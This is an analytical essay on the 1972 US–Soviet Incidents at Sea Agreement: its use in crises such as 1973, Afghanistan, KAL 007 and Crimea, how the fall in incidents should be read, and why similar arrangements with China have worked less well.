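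Washington kept the carriers in a fixed area south of Crete to show its concern about the war. This made them easier to hit, because the Soviet ships following them had little trouble keeping them in range. The Soviet commander, Admiral Yevgenii Volobuyev, wanted to keep the Americans nervous. His crews once dropped a grenade into the water, as if signalling to a submarine, and watched the American search flights increase.

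On 19 October Admiral Daniel Murphy, commander of the American Sixth Fleet, sent Volobuyev a semaphore message asking the Soviet squadron to comply with INCSEA and not aim its guns and missiles at American ships. The State Department also complained to the Soviet Foreign Ministry. Volobuyev's staff thought American jets and helicopters were breaking the rules just as much, but naval headquarters in Moscow ordered the squadron to comply more closely.

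Murphy could cite a specific rule to his opponent during a crisis, and the Soviet command accepted that it applied. But Goldstein and Zhukov link the order from Moscow to the State Department's complaint. If they are right, the first important complaint under the agreement succeeded at least partly through the diplomatic channel, which the agreement was supposed to let the navies bypass.

The improvement did not last. On 24 October the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, told Nixon that the Soviet Union might intervene alone to enforce a cease-fire, and the next day the United States put its forces on alert worldwide. From 26 October Soviet ships and submarines practised attacks on the American carriers and amphibious ships, using the real ships as targets. INCSEA forbids ships to simulate attacks by aiming weapons, but a crew can rehearse part of an attack on charts and radar screens, so some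 of the drills may have been legal, though they were very close to what the rule was meant to prevent. On 30 October Semenov wrote, "The pressure has risen to the breaking point."

Tension eased that afternoon, when the carriers moved west with Washington's permission. The Soviet ships began to disperse on 3 November, but they resumed their drills for a few days, and Gorshkov did not allow a large reduction until mid-November.

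Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, says the agreement passed its first major test in the 1973 war. That is fair if the test was whether the two fleets avoided colliding or shooting at each other, since Goldstein and Zhukov describe neither. The claim is less convincing if it means that crews obeyed the rules. During a crisis over Jordan in September 1970, before the agreement, the Soviet squadron loaded missiles onto launcher rails in plain view of the Americans and tracked their aircraft with fire-control radar. The squadron's behaviour in 1973 was not obviously better. Neither government wanted a war with the other in either year, which probably explains most of the restraint.

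Israel, which was not a party to the agreement, could also have drawn both fleets into the fighting even if they had kept every rule. On the night of 11 October Israeli forces attacking the Syrian port of Tartus accidentally sank a Soviet merchant ship, the Ilya Mechnikov. Moscow then authorised its captains to fire on Israeli planes and ships that threatened Soviet convoys. On 16 October a Soviet minesweeper and a landing ship at Latakia, another Syrian port, fired at approaching Israeli jets.

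### Afghanistan and the Harlan County

According to Winkler's dissertation, several quiet years followed until changes in American strategy brought the fleets into closer contact. Then, in December 1979, Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. The next annual review was due in Moscow on 12 May 1980. In April the United States alleged eight Soviet breaches around the landing ship Harlan County in the Barents Sea, the last on 26 April.

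Officials in Washington nearly postponed the review, as Winkler describes in his anniversary article for the Naval Historical Foundation. Because of Afghanistan, civilians in the Pentagon had already considered delaying it or moving it to a neutral city such as Vienna. After the Harlan County incidents, Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, also considered a delay. On 29 April, Vice Admiral S. R. Foley asked the responsible assistant secretary of defense to approve a 90-day postponement if Hayward wanted one.

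The Pentagon did not approve postponing the review. M. J. Cifrino, the legal adviser, warned that the Soviets could call a postponement a breach of the agreement and insist on renegotiating it. Moscow had wanted fixed distances from the start, so renegotiation would probably have reopened that argument at a bad time. Cifrino also pointed out that the review was the place to seek redress for violations, so violations were a poor reason to delay it. Two weeks later the American delegation was in Moscow discussing the Harlan County.

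In this case some of the Navy's most senior officers wanted the option of delaying the meeting, and a lawyer's reading of the agreement kept it on schedule. Officers were therefore not always the ones protecting INCSEA from politicians. An informal understanding between the navies would have given the lawyer a much weaker basis for his argument.

The Americans showed their displeasure by cutting back the social programme. They declined the more lavish events outside Moscow. This annoyed the Soviet officers, who kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The United States kept to this "saltines and seltzer" format under President Reagan. The delegations had met at the National War College in 1979, but in 1981 they met at a reserve centre in the Anacostia district of Washington, and the Soviet visitors went to the Smithsonian and to a home and garden store in the Virginia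 suburbs. In 1982 Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, forbade the American delegation to stay overnight outside Moscow.

None of this seems to have harmed the discussions, which Winkler calls cordial in 1981, 1982 and 1983. Lehman, the navy secretary, said after the 1983 review that the agreement had "worked very well". He also described this part of relations with Moscow, according to the Federation of American Scientists, as "getting better rather than worse", which few American officials would have said about any other part that year.

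### The search for KAL 007

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 west of Sakhalin Island, killing all 269 people on board. When American and Japanese ships searched for the wreckage, the Soviet Navy tried to interfere. Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth later told Winkler that this was "a very severe challenge to the agreement".

The United States complained through the agreement's procedure. Foley, who had asked for permission to delay the 1980 review, now commanded the Pacific Fleet. He recalled that the Americans told the Soviets to "cut it out" if INCSEA meant anything, and that the Soviets did. At the 1984 review, Kurth found the Soviet delegation very conciliatory and willing to talk openly about what its ships had done.

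This is probably the best piece of evidence that the navy-to-navy channel could change behaviour in a crisis. The Soviet government was publicly defending the shooting at the time, so its navy had no obvious political reason to be accommodating. But Foley gives no dates, so it is hard to tell whether the Soviet ships stopped because of the complaint or because the search was winding down. The accounts of the complaint and the review also come only from American officers.

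In March 1985 a Soviet sentry in East Germany shot and killed Major Arthur Nicholson, an American officer in a military liaison mission there. The killing disrupted that year's review of the agreement, even though it involved no ships or aircraft. The navies later resumed their meetings and discussed the Black Sea collisions at one in 1988.

As relations worsened, INCSEA became one of the few direct contacts between the two militaries. Winkler's dissertation calls it the only one, but Nicholson's mission was also an official link with the Soviet army in Germany. With so little contact, the review was valuable, and it was also one of the few military meetings that either government could disrupt in protest.

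### Crimea and the Donald Cook

After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, the US Navy stopped communicating regularly with its Russian counterpart. The two sides had held a review in Russia in November 2013. They held none in 2014 and met again in June 2015, at the American base in Naples, according to Stars and Stripes. Less than two weeks before that meeting, by the American account, a Russian jet had flown within ten feet of a US Air Force reconnaissance plane over the Black Sea. Vice Admiral James Foggo, a senior American commander in Europe, called the discussions "frank and professional".

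On 11 and 12 April 2016, Russian Su-24 attack planes repeatedly flew low over the American destroyer Donald Cook in the Baltic. An American official estimated that one came within thirty feet, close enough to raise wakes in the water around the ship. Later that week, a Russian fighter did a barrel roll over an American reconnaissance plane. Neither manoeuvre seems to have met INCSEA's duty of caution. TASS, the Russian state news agency, stressed that the destroyer had been about 70 kilometres from a Russian naval base, but the agreement gave Moscow no grounds to complain about the ship's location because it was on the high seas.

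The navies held their next review on 8 June 2016 in Moscow, according to TASS and U.S. European Command. Copp, a Stars and Stripes reporter, places it in Naples, probably confusing it with the previous year's meeting. The Russian Defence Ministry said the delegations drew up recommendations that emphasised the use of agreed signals and communication channels. It also said the Russian side had proposed ways to adapt the agreement "to the current situation", but gave no details.

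The American complaint had no quick effect. In July Copp reported two more close encounters between American warships and Russian forces in the Mediterranean the previous month, and another Su-24 flew close to the destroyer Porter in February 2017. By contrast, Soviet ships had apparently backed off after the complaint over KAL 007. The most likely reason for the difference is that the low passes were deliberate signals about NATO forces near Russia's coasts.

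Winkler described the 2016 passes as rare hiccups in the agreement's 44-year history. That slightly understates them, since they went on for some time, but nobody was hurt and the delegations kept meeting every summer until 2019.

### After the invasion of Ukraine

The last review that the US Navy appears to have announced took place in Moscow on 25 May 2021, the agreement's 49th anniversary. The navies may have met since then without saying so. But the US Navy publicised each of the previous four reviews, so more than five years without an announcement suggests that the meetings have stopped.

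The break may have begun before the war. Washington and Moscow suspended high-level military contacts in the autumn of 2021, before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The US Navy does not seem to have given up on the review immediately after the invasion. Less than two weeks later, on 8 March 2022, Vice Admiral Merz told the fleet to report more incidents for use in the next consultations.

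The agreement's fiftieth anniversary came in May 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Delegations from both countries had marked the fortieth by drinking vodka together at the Naval Observatory in Washington. For the fiftieth, Winkler wrote that the invasion could justify abandoning agreements of this kind with Russia, but he argued for keeping them because their negotiators had designed them for such periods of tension.

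Senior officers still gave some warnings directly. On 27 November 2024 General Valery Gerasimov, the head of the Russian General Staff, telephoned his American counterpart, General Charles Q. Brown, to warn him of Russian missile launches planned for the eastern Mediterranean. ABC News' *Russia's top military officer gave his US counterpart advance notice* describes the call as a rare contact and their first since Brown took office in October 2023. Russia's Defence Ministry said the aim was to prevent incidents with American and NATO warships near the area. INCSEA requires only a radio broadcast to mariners in such cases, so Gerasimov's call may mean that Moscow did not trust routine channels to be enough.

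On 5 February 2026, U.S. European Command announced that the two governments had agreed in Abu Dhabi to restore high-level military contacts. The agreement gives General Alexus Grynkewich, who commands American forces in Europe, a direct line to Gerasimov. It followed talks on ending the war in Ukraine, so it depends on political relations, which the naval channel was designed not to do. gCaptain's *US and Russia Reestablish Military Hotline After 3 Years of Silence* (2026) discusses how the line could improve safety at sea but does not mention INCSEA or a new review.

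The agreement is probably still in force. It would have renewed automatically on 25 May 2023, during the war, and again on 25 May 2026, and there is no public sign that either government gave notice to end it. Its rules of conduct therefore still appear to bind both navies, but the annual meeting it requires has apparently lapsed. By Cifrino's reasoning in 1980, each side might now accuse the other of a breach.

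Moscow still says it values such agreements. In October 2026 the Russian embassy in Copenhagen announced that Denmark had refused even to discuss one. The embassy said that Russia had long had similar agreements with many NATO countries (Kartashov, 2026, *Дания отказалась от предложения РФ по предотвращению инцидентов на море*). The remarks he reports do not name the United States, and the embassy was trying to make Denmark look unreasonable. Still, Moscow would have been less likely to make that argument if it regarded its 1972 agreement with Washington as defunct.

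The embassy was responding to a series of encounters with Danish helicopters. It said one helicopter had come within ten metres of a Russian warship in June 2026. On 14 September a Russian warship fired two flares towards a Danish helicopter that had come to photograph it in international waters (Jacobsen, 2026, *Russian frigate fires flares towards Danish military helicopter*). Denmark and Russia have no agreed rules for such encounters and no regular forum for arguing about them afterwards.

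Britain has had both since 1986, but in July 2026 a Russian patrol plane repeatedly approached the carrier HMS Prince of Wales off Iceland and dropped sonar devices, according to CBS News' *U.K. fighter jets intercept Russian plane near aircraft carrier off Iceland*. The British defence ministry said the plane flew "unnecessarily close".

Joint patrols create a further difficulty because INCSEA covers how American and Russian ships behave towards each other, but not the Chinese ships sailing with the Russians. In the summer of 2023, for example, American destroyers shadowed a combined Russian and Chinese flotilla near Alaska's Aleutian Islands, according to *US Navy ships shadowed Russian-Chinese flotilla off Alaskan islands* (Ziezulewicz, 2023).

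### How many incidents there were

The statistic most often given for INCSEA's success is a fall in incidents from one hundred a year to forty. Pedrozo (2012), a retired US Navy lawyer, says this happened within two years of the agreement taking effect. He took the figure from an earlier source and, where he gives it, does not explain who counted the incidents or what qualified as one.

Winkler's book *Incidents at Sea* lists individual incidents. Bogart's *Book Review* puts the total at some 250 before the agreement and more than 300 after it, an apparent increase.

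| Count | Period | Total | Yearly average | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedrozo | Before the agreement | Not given | 100 | "Incidents", undefined |
| Pedrozo | Two years after it took effect | Not given | 40 | "Incidents", undefined |
| Winkler's book, in Bogart | 1945–1972 | About 250 | About 9 | Hostile encounters with Soviet forces or Soviet clients |
| Winkler's book, in Bogart | 1972–2016 | Over 300 | About 7 | Reportable incidents with Soviet, Russian or Chinese forces |

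Pedrozo and Winkler must be counting different things, because at Pedrozo's rate of one hundred incidents a year, it would have taken only two and a half years to reach Winkler's total for 1945 to 1972. Pedrozo's figure presumably includes many minor events, such as a searchlight shone on a ship's bridge, that do not appear in the records Winkler used. The figures do not contradict each other, but neither can confirm the other.

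The apparent increase in Winkler's list comes mostly from comparing periods of different lengths. The later period is 44 years long and the earlier one 27, so the yearly average fell by about a quarter. Incidents with Moscow fell further than that, because the later total includes encounters with China. The agreement also gave American crews a reason to report minor breaches they might previously have ignored, which would raise the later total. The 27-year average hides the rise in incidents at sea during the 1960s, the fairest decade to compare with the years after 1972.

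People who knew the system agree that incidents fell. Winkler writes that they "dropped off substantially" in the agreement's first decade, and Lehman said in 1985 that the number was "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". They are probably right that incidents fell, but it is harder to determine how much of the fall was due to the agreement.

### Why a fall in incidents proves little on its own

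The number of incidents depends on how often the two sides meet as well as on how they behave. Suppose the two navies' ships and aircraft met 1,000 times in one year and had 100 incidents, then met 400 times a few years later and had 40. Incidents would have fallen by 60 percent, but there would still be one for every ten meetings. Pedrozo's figures are as consistent with fewer meetings as with better conduct.

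Incidents had also fallen earlier without any agreement. Aerial incidents with the Soviets "plummeted" once American reconnaissance satellites were in operation, according to the Hampton Roads Naval Museum. American planes no longer had to fly so many missions near the Soviet border.

Contact between the two fleets changed again at almost the same time as INCSEA took effect. In July 1972, two months after the signing, Egypt expelled Soviet air force personnel. Goldstein and Zhukov write that the Soviet squadron lost much of its ability to conduct reconnaissance in the Mediterranean as a result. Soviet planes had used Egyptian airfields to watch the Sixth Fleet, so American ships there would have seen fewer of them even if the pilots' behavior had not changed. American forces also withdrew from Vietnam in early 1973, and the war had been one of the main reasons the two fleets shared waters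 in Asia. Both changes fall within the two years covered by Pedrozo's figure.

Détente may also have reduced the number of incidents. In May 1972, Nixon and Brezhnev signed a statement of principles that committed both countries to restraint, and captains on both sides had less reason to expect praise for harassing the other's ships. The effects of détente and the agreement are very hard to separate because the agreement was partly a product of détente. In the reviews of the early 1980s, Lehman still reported fewer incidents, even though détente had collapsed and the fleets were meeting more often. This is somewhat better evidence of the agreement's effect than the fall in incidents during its first two years.

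More contact can also make conduct look worse than it is. Before 2014 American warships visited the Black Sea a handful of times a year, and by 2015 they went almost once a month. Even if Russian pilots had been as careful as before, the US Navy would have had more close passes to report. Navy officials said in 2015 that most of the encounters there were routine and harmless. The pass over the Donald Cook was clearly neither, but in a yearly total it and a brief searchlight beam would each count as one incident.

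A useful measure would be the share of encounters in which either side broke the rules, with serious breaches counted separately. The US Navy may have the data for recent years. Its crews film or photograph many encounters with Russian forces, including safe ones, and since 2022 its regional commands have had to check each report of these encounters for violations of INCSEA. The Navy does not appear to have published the results. For the 1960s and 1970s, researchers would have to go through both navies' logs to work out how often their ships and aircraft met.

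## Why the agreement held with Moscow and proved hard to repeat with Beijing

China and the United States have signed rules that repeat some of INCSEA's wording, and their officers usually meet every year to discuss safety at sea. Yet Chinese crews have harassed American ships and aircraft near China's coast on and off for a quarter of a century. The main reason is probably that Beijing wants American surveillance there to stop, whereas Moscow ran similar operations of its own and wanted them to be safe. If so, INCSEA lasted more because both navies wanted safe encounters than because of its text or procedures. The officers who ran it tend to give more credit to the procedures and to each other.

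### Shared seamanship and private talks

Winkler attributes much of the agreement's success to the seafaring profession. Rush, in a review of *Incidents at Sea*, summarises Winkler's view as an innate tie between mariners that crosses nationalities. Griffiths, a former Canadian naval officer, agrees and cites the confrontation between Canadian and Spanish warships over fishing rights in 1994 and 1995. Politicians and newspapers in both countries were furious, but the two admirals spoke almost constantly, and there was little chance that their ships would fire. The admirals already knew each other through NATO, however, so the alliance may explain their restraint just as well as their shared profession does.

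American and Chinese crews provide a better test because they have behaved differently in different places. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, describe the two navies as cooperative and professional when they met on anti-piracy patrols in the Gulf of Aden. Dangerous encounters happened almost entirely in waters near China. Chinese captains were no less skilled near home, so their orders or their government's aims must have differed. Shared seamanship helps crews stay safe once their governments want them to, but it does not create that political will.

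According to McKinney's review of *Incidents at Sea*, Winkler also stresses the direct contact through attachés and the annual review. McKinney also describes the 1988 meeting, at which the two navies discussed the Black Sea collisions. A Soviet admiral complained that American voyages through Soviet coastal waters were "unnecessarily provocative". Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, who led the American delegation, agreed and later recommended that the United States "back off". He was siding with a rival against his own government's policy, so he must have found the discussion persuasive. But Mustin could only recommend a change, and the two governments took another fifteen months to settle the dispute.

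Another common explanation for the agreement's success is the privacy of its annual reviews. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones alluded to this in the title of his classic 1985 analysis in *International Security*, "A Quiet Success for Arms Control". But American and Chinese officers also keep the details of their talks private, and the harassment has continued, so privacy may be necessary for candour but has not been enough to change conduct.

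### Equal exposure, orders from above and naval prestige

Redden and Saunders identify three reasons why the two governments wanted an agreement around 1970. The first was fear of escalation, which they think probably mattered most. Earlier incidents in the air had involved a few planes in known places, with pilots under constant control from the ground, so leaders had time to think. At sea, many ships could be close together, and a collision between two might draw in the rest before anyone ashore understood what was happening. The Soviet navy's 1970 exercise Okean, with more than 200 vessels, showed how large such a gathering could be.

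The two fleets had also started to spy on each other in much the same way. By the late 1960s Soviet trawlers and Tu-95 aircraft were regularly collecting intelligence off both American coasts and around American fleets. Their crews were as vulnerable to harassment as the Americans who watched the Soviet Union. Rules that kept surveillance safe therefore protected something each navy valued. Neither side had to give up a ship or a mission to follow the rules, and crews could easily see some breaches, such as an aimed gun.

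The third reason was détente. It cannot explain why the agreement survived the early 1980s, after détente had ended, but the other two reasons still applied then. Redden and Saunders admit that they lack the evidence to weigh the three reasons precisely, and they rely on Winkler for much of what they say about Soviet motives.

Dangerous encounters fell sharply from late 1968 through 1969, when no agreement existed, and rose again in 1970. One account attributes the fall partly to American expressions of concern. Moscow could evidently restrain its captains when it chose to, which supports the view that orders from above mattered more than the written rules.

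Political leaders had their own reasons to back the agreement. Moss argues in *Revisit Incidents at Sea* (U.S. Naval Institute) that President Nixon's early push to ratify the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty convinced Moscow that he was serious about better relations. Herbert Okun, deputy head of the American delegation, was confident of a deal once he heard that Nixon would visit Moscow, because "leaders want to sign agreements at summits." Griffiths gives sailors much credit but accepts that politicians must first allow them enough "political space" to talk freely.

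The Soviet navy also had something to gain at home. Captain Edward Melanson, a veteran of the American delegation, told Winkler that the Americans saw INCSEA as a technical agreement, but he thought the Soviet navy valued it politically because dealing directly with the US Navy "set their service apart from the rest". This would explain why the Soviet delegation was conciliatory at the 1984 review. But Melanson was guessing at Soviet motives, and the delegates may have just wanted to ease tensions after a very bad year.

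Yuan Zhang's talk at the Wilson Center presented the agreement as a change in the form of the US–Soviet confrontation. Zhang would probably find this account too favourable. The record partly supports that view, since the two fleets went on following each other and Soviet ships practised attacks on American carriers in 1973. But a change of form can still save lives if destroyers follow carriers at a safer distance. Zhang's explanation of why the agreement lasted is more useful. If both governments kept it because it suited their other aims, it should be hard to repeat with a government whose aims it would obstruct.

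### The agreements modelled on INCSEA

Many governments have copied or adapted the 1972 text. Griffiths counts eleven other countries that made such agreements with the Soviet Union or Russia, including Britain in 1986, Norway in 1990, Japan in 1993 and South Korea in 1994. Japan and South Korea signed after the Cold War had ended, partly because talks were already under way and Russia's future was uncertain. They also liked the compulsory yearly meeting, which was not about politics. As incidents became rarer, some of these meetings grew into general talks between naval staffs.

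Agreements that did not involve Moscow had more mixed results:

| Parties | What they did | How it differed from INCSEA, or what became of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greece and Turkey | Agreed on guidelines for the high seas and international airspace in the 1980s | No yearly meeting and no direct communication between crews; special care during the tourist season |
| Poland and West Germany | Signed an agreement in 1990 | Similar wording to INCSEA |
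| Arab states and Israel | Naval experts agreed on a draft during the peace talks of 1993 to 1995 | The talks collapsed before political leaders considered it |
| India and Pakistan | Foreign ministers promised an agreement in 1999 | Talks were reportedly continuing when the 2008 Mumbai attack interrupted them |
| Malaysia and Indonesia | Navy chiefs signed guidelines in 2001 | More complex than INCSEA and adapted to local conditions |

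The agreements with Moscow show that navies find the format useful, but most of them are weak evidence of whether it can survive hostility, because the parties signed when relations were improving. The Middle Eastern and South Asian cases are more informative. In the Middle East, naval experts from countries that had fought each other were able to agree on a text, and retired Indian and Pakistani officers studied the idea together in detail. Neither effort produced a signed agreement, because the political process around each one failed.

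Governments have had less success with agreements among many countries. Sweden proposed one at the United Nations in 1989, and Moscow made a similar proposal to a European security conference in 1990. Griffiths thinks both failed mainly because a large forum is a poor place to discuss sensitive problems between two states.

### Talks without rules: the MMCA

The US Defense Department and China's defence ministry signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) on 19 January 1998. Some writers now suggest it as a template for talks on AI. The agreement's full title refers to "a consultation mechanism to strengthen military maritime safety". Winkler, who advised the American delegation, recalls in his 2023 article for the U.S. Naval Institute that the Americans kept the phrase "incidents at sea" out of the title because they thought it belonged to the Cold War and did not suit the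 relationship they wanted with China.

Like INCSEA, the MMCA provides for yearly meetings that the two sides host in turn, but it contains no signals or rules for captains and pilots. According to Redden and Saunders, American officers mainly wanted to use the meetings to work out procedures that would keep ships and aircraft apart, while Chinese officers wanted to discuss wider political and military questions. Chinese officials generally hold that political relations have to be good before officers can solve difficult military problems. The US Navy learned from the Soviet case that officers can solve such problems even when political relations are poor.

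The first serious test came in the spring of 2001. On 23 March a Chinese frigate threatened the American survey ship Bowditch in the Yellow Sea and ordered it to leave China's exclusive economic zone, which reaches up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. On 1 April a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about seventy miles off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the badly damaged EP-3 landed at a Chinese military airfield without clearance. China held its crew for eleven days.

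The American ambassador secured the crew's release by writing in a letter that his government was "sorry" for the pilot's death and the unauthorised landing. Washington then insisted that the letter was not an admission of fault. The two governments also argued about whether Chinese technicians could examine the plane. Chinese commentators pointed out that American technicians had taken apart a Soviet fighter in 1976, after a defector flew it to Japan. As in the Walker affair of 1967, a dispute about how two crews had manoeuvred became a public quarrel about national honour.

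Griffiths thinks a stronger agreement could have helped. The Chinese pilot had communicated only by hand signals, which the Americans did not understand. Shared radio frequencies and codes might have made his intentions clear. With one in place, the two headquarters could also have exchanged urgent messages, and officers could have met privately afterwards to establish what had happened.

His argument is convincing on communication between pilots, although he concedes that ordinary good airmanship would also have prevented the collision. It is weaker on the other two points. INCSEA itself provides no emergency line between headquarters, and a forum for discussing the collision did exist. Officials took it up at a special MMCA meeting in Guam that September and at another in Beijing in December. By then, according to Redden and Saunders, the two militaries had broken off most of their other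 contacts. The MMCA meetings seem to have failed because American officials wanted to discuss unsafe flying, while Chinese officials wanted to discuss why the plane was there at all.

### Fishing boats and cargo ships

After 2001 the Chinese navy became more careful, but other Chinese vessels took over the harassment. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, links the change to new legal arguments from Beijing. When China passed a law in 2002 to regulate surveys in its waters, ships from its oceanographic agency began confronting the Americans. When China began to complain in 2006 and 2007 about harm to fishing and the marine environment, patrol boats from its fisheries agency appeared.

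On 8 March 2009 five Chinese vessels surrounded the Impeccable, an unarmed American surveillance ship that was towing a long cable of underwater microphones south of Hainan. Only one belonged to the navy. Two were patrol vessels from civilian agencies, and the other two were small cargo ships, which made most of the dangerous maneuvers. The cargo ships passed close behind the Impeccable and tried to snag its cable, then stopped in front of it, forcing it to make an emergency stop. In May two Chinese fishing boats came within ninety feet of another surveillance ship, the Victorious, whose crew sprayed them with a hose.

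An agreement worded like INCSEA would not have covered most of these vessels. Even the 1973 protocol puts no duties on merchant crews. Beijing could in theory have accepted responsibility for every vessel it directed, but it would have had an easy excuse to avoid it because the cargo ships and fishing boats were officially private. Pedrozo nevertheless thinks the American videos clearly show them acting for the government.

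### Rules that bind nobody

The United States and China acquired rules of conduct in April 2014, when 21 Pacific navies endorsed the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) in Qingdao, China. CUES grew out of a signalling system that a regional working group had introduced in 2000. The group had borrowed the idea of ship-to-ship signals from INCSEA after deciding that a full agreement for the western Pacific had too many drawbacks. CUES is voluntary, and nobody rules on disputes.

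In November 2014 the American and Chinese defence ministers signed a memorandum on safe encounters between ships, and ten months later the two sides added an annex on encounters between aircraft. The memorandum uses INCSEA's language on simulated attacks with guns and torpedo tubes, and adds fire-control radars, which direct weapons at a target. The two sides are to review how they apply the memorandum at their MMCA meetings. Together, the MMCA, CUES and the memorandum contain most of INCSEA's provisions.

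The US–China documents lack INCSEA's legal obligations, as Mark Valencia, a scholar at a Chinese institute for South China Sea studies, explains in Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* INCSEA specifies what each side's crews "shall" do, while the US–China documents use "should" and "may". Their annex on aircraft lets pilots decide what counts as a safe separation, so a Chinese pilot can call an interception professional when the American crew calls it reckless.

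Another critique, published on the legal website Lawfare, objects that the annex mostly repeats duties that already bind China. It also argues that the annex helps Beijing avoid blame when a fast fighter intercepts a slow surveillance plane, because it shares responsibility equally between the two aircraft. *When Eagle Meets Dragon* is more favourable to the memorandum, but points out that neither it nor the MMCA provides for enforcement.

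Neither INCSEA nor the Chinese rules include enforcement, so its absence cannot explain why the Chinese rules have worked less well. INCSEA's binding status may have mattered more, as it did when a Pentagon lawyer kept the 1980 review on schedule. Winkler also notes that INCSEA is an agreement between two governments, while the Chinese documents are between defence ministries. He thinks that a ministry's signature carries less weight in the Chinese Communist Party's system, and that this has made it easier for the central government to order the ministry to break off talks. Still, INCSEA's legal status has apparently not kept the reviews with Russia going.

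### The argument over a US–China INCSEA

Several senior officers have called for a real agreement with China. Admiral Timothy Keating backed the idea in 2007, before he took command of American forces in the Pacific. After the Impeccable incident, retired admiral Eric McVadon also backed it, and a writer for the Federation of American Scientists called such an agreement "long overdue".

Pedrozo, who worked at the Pentagon during the MMCA negotiations, thinks an INCSEA-style agreement with China would be a mistake. His first objection is that the US and Chinese navies were unequal. The Soviet navy had operated worldwide, but in 2012 China's stayed mostly in its own region and had no aircraft carrier in service. Such an agreement would have treated the Chinese navy as an equal and raised its prestige, which might have helped it win a larger share of China's defence budget.

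The point about unequal navies is out of date. China commissioned its first carrier a few months after Pedrozo wrote, and it now has three carriers and more warships than the United States. The prestige argument was always doubtful. Redden and Saunders think an agreement would have the opposite effect, because the Chinese navy gains public support and money by standing up to the Americans. If they are right, Chinese admirals have less reason to want an agreement than Soviet admirals did.

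Pedrozo's second main objection is that China and the United States already have enough rules. Admiral Gary Roughead, then head of the US Navy, made the same point in 2011 when a journalist asked about an agreement like INCSEA. "We have one," he said. "It is called the rules of the road." Pedrozo argues that INCSEA was needed in 1972 because the modern version of those rules did not come into force until 1977. But an earlier version already bound both navies, and they still needed INCSEA to deal with surveillance, aimed weapons and aircraft. The argument that existing rules are enough has become stronger since 2014 because China and the United States now have separate rules on most of those subjects.

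Pedrozo also fears that China would use the negotiations to demand minimum distances from its coast, then fewer surveillance flights, and finally none. The Soviets asked for fixed distances at repeated reviews and never got them, so China's demands would not necessarily lead to concessions. He replies that American negotiators have been weaker with Beijing. This is a judgment about American politics, and his examples, such as the 2011 decision not to sell fighters to Taiwan, have little to do with naval talks.

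Griffiths and Valencia start from the premise that neither the United States nor China wants a young pilot's mistake to cause a crisis between nuclear powers. Both countries would therefore gain from a procedure that helps crews avoid accidents and helps officers discuss them. Griffiths thinks INCSEA worked because it dealt only with safety and left political disputes alone. Valencia expects less from an agreement because he does not believe the encounters are really "unplanned". He says Chinese crews intercept American ones to send a message, and that only a political compromise can change that. He still argues that a binding agreement could make encounters rarer and less dangerous, and that negotiating one would force the two governments to face their disagreement about the law.

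Valencia's version of the argument is stronger because it explains why good procedures have disappointed so far. It also means a treaty alone would probably achieve little.

### Beijing's objection to surveillance

The agreement has been hard to repeat with Beijing mainly because China regards American surveillance in its exclusive economic zone as hostile and illegal. Its lawyers cite the requirement in the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea that states use the sea for "peaceful purposes". The United States, which has never ratified the convention, treats the zone as international waters for military purposes, and most countries side with it. The Diplomat's *US-China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015) argues that the rules agreed in 2014 and 2015 do not address this dispute.

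Appeals to safety have had little effect because, as Redden and Saunders explain, Chinese harassment relies on danger. They describe it as what the strategist Thomas Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance". A pilot who flies too close makes a collision more likely without intending one, and Beijing hopes the risk will persuade Washington to fly elsewhere. A rule that made these encounters safe would take away that pressure. One Chinese officer told American counterparts that his side cared about its people's safety, "but we care about national security more".

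Soviet captains also used danger to drive American ships away, but Moscow disputed less of the sea than Beijing does. Although Moscow protested about American exercises near its coast, by 1972 it accepted that American warships could operate on the high seas. Its strongest objection applied within twelve miles of the coast, where INCSEA did not prevent the 1988 collisions in the Black Sea. Beijing objects similarly to surveillance as far out as 200 miles. Most American encounters with China therefore resemble the Black Sea dispute more than the encounters for which the American and Soviet navies wrote INCSEA.

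McKinney therefore suggests looking to the 1989 settlement on innocent passage as well as the 1972 agreement. A similar bargain with Beijing might combine a public Chinese statement on navigation rights with an unspoken American promise to conduct fewer provocative operations. It would be harder to arrange this time because the US Navy values the intelligence it gathers off China, whereas it lost little by ending the Black Sea voyages, which were largely demonstrations.

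There is some reason to expect Beijing's interests to change. In 2012 Redden and Saunders predicted that they might change over ten to fifteen years, as China acquired a larger navy and more distant interests to protect. Chinese ships were already surveying parts of Japan's exclusive economic zone by then. China now has much more surveillance of its own to protect. In August 2026 Japan sent up fighters to monitor Chinese surveillance aircraft near Nagasaki and Okinawa (Hill 2026, *Japan scrambled to monitor Chinese surveillance aircraft*).

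So far this has not led Beijing to accept American surveillance. In June 2026 a Beijing research group counted about 1,200 missions that large American reconnaissance aircraft flew over the South China Sea in 2025. Global Times' *US military maintaining high-intensity South China Sea operations raises risks* (2026) presents the flights as part of an increasingly dangerous American presence. The newspaper and the research group have an interest in making the American effort look threatening, but the number shows how much activity Beijing would have to tolerate. Beijing can also spy on Japan while objecting to American flights, as long as nobody makes it choose.

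### Military talks since 2022

Beijing has stopped military talks several times to punish Washington, usually over Taiwan. In August 2022 it cancelled meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island. Encounters in the air became more aggressive in this period, and Admiral Samuel Paparo, who was about to take command of American forces in the region, said he believed Chinese crews had "been directed to be more aggressive". If he was right, better contact between officers could have done little to prevent these encounters.

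Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to reopen the channels when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. The following April the two militaries met to discuss unsafe encounters (Baldor, 2024, *US-Chinese military talks resume on safety in the air and at sea*). They have held MMCA meetings every year since.

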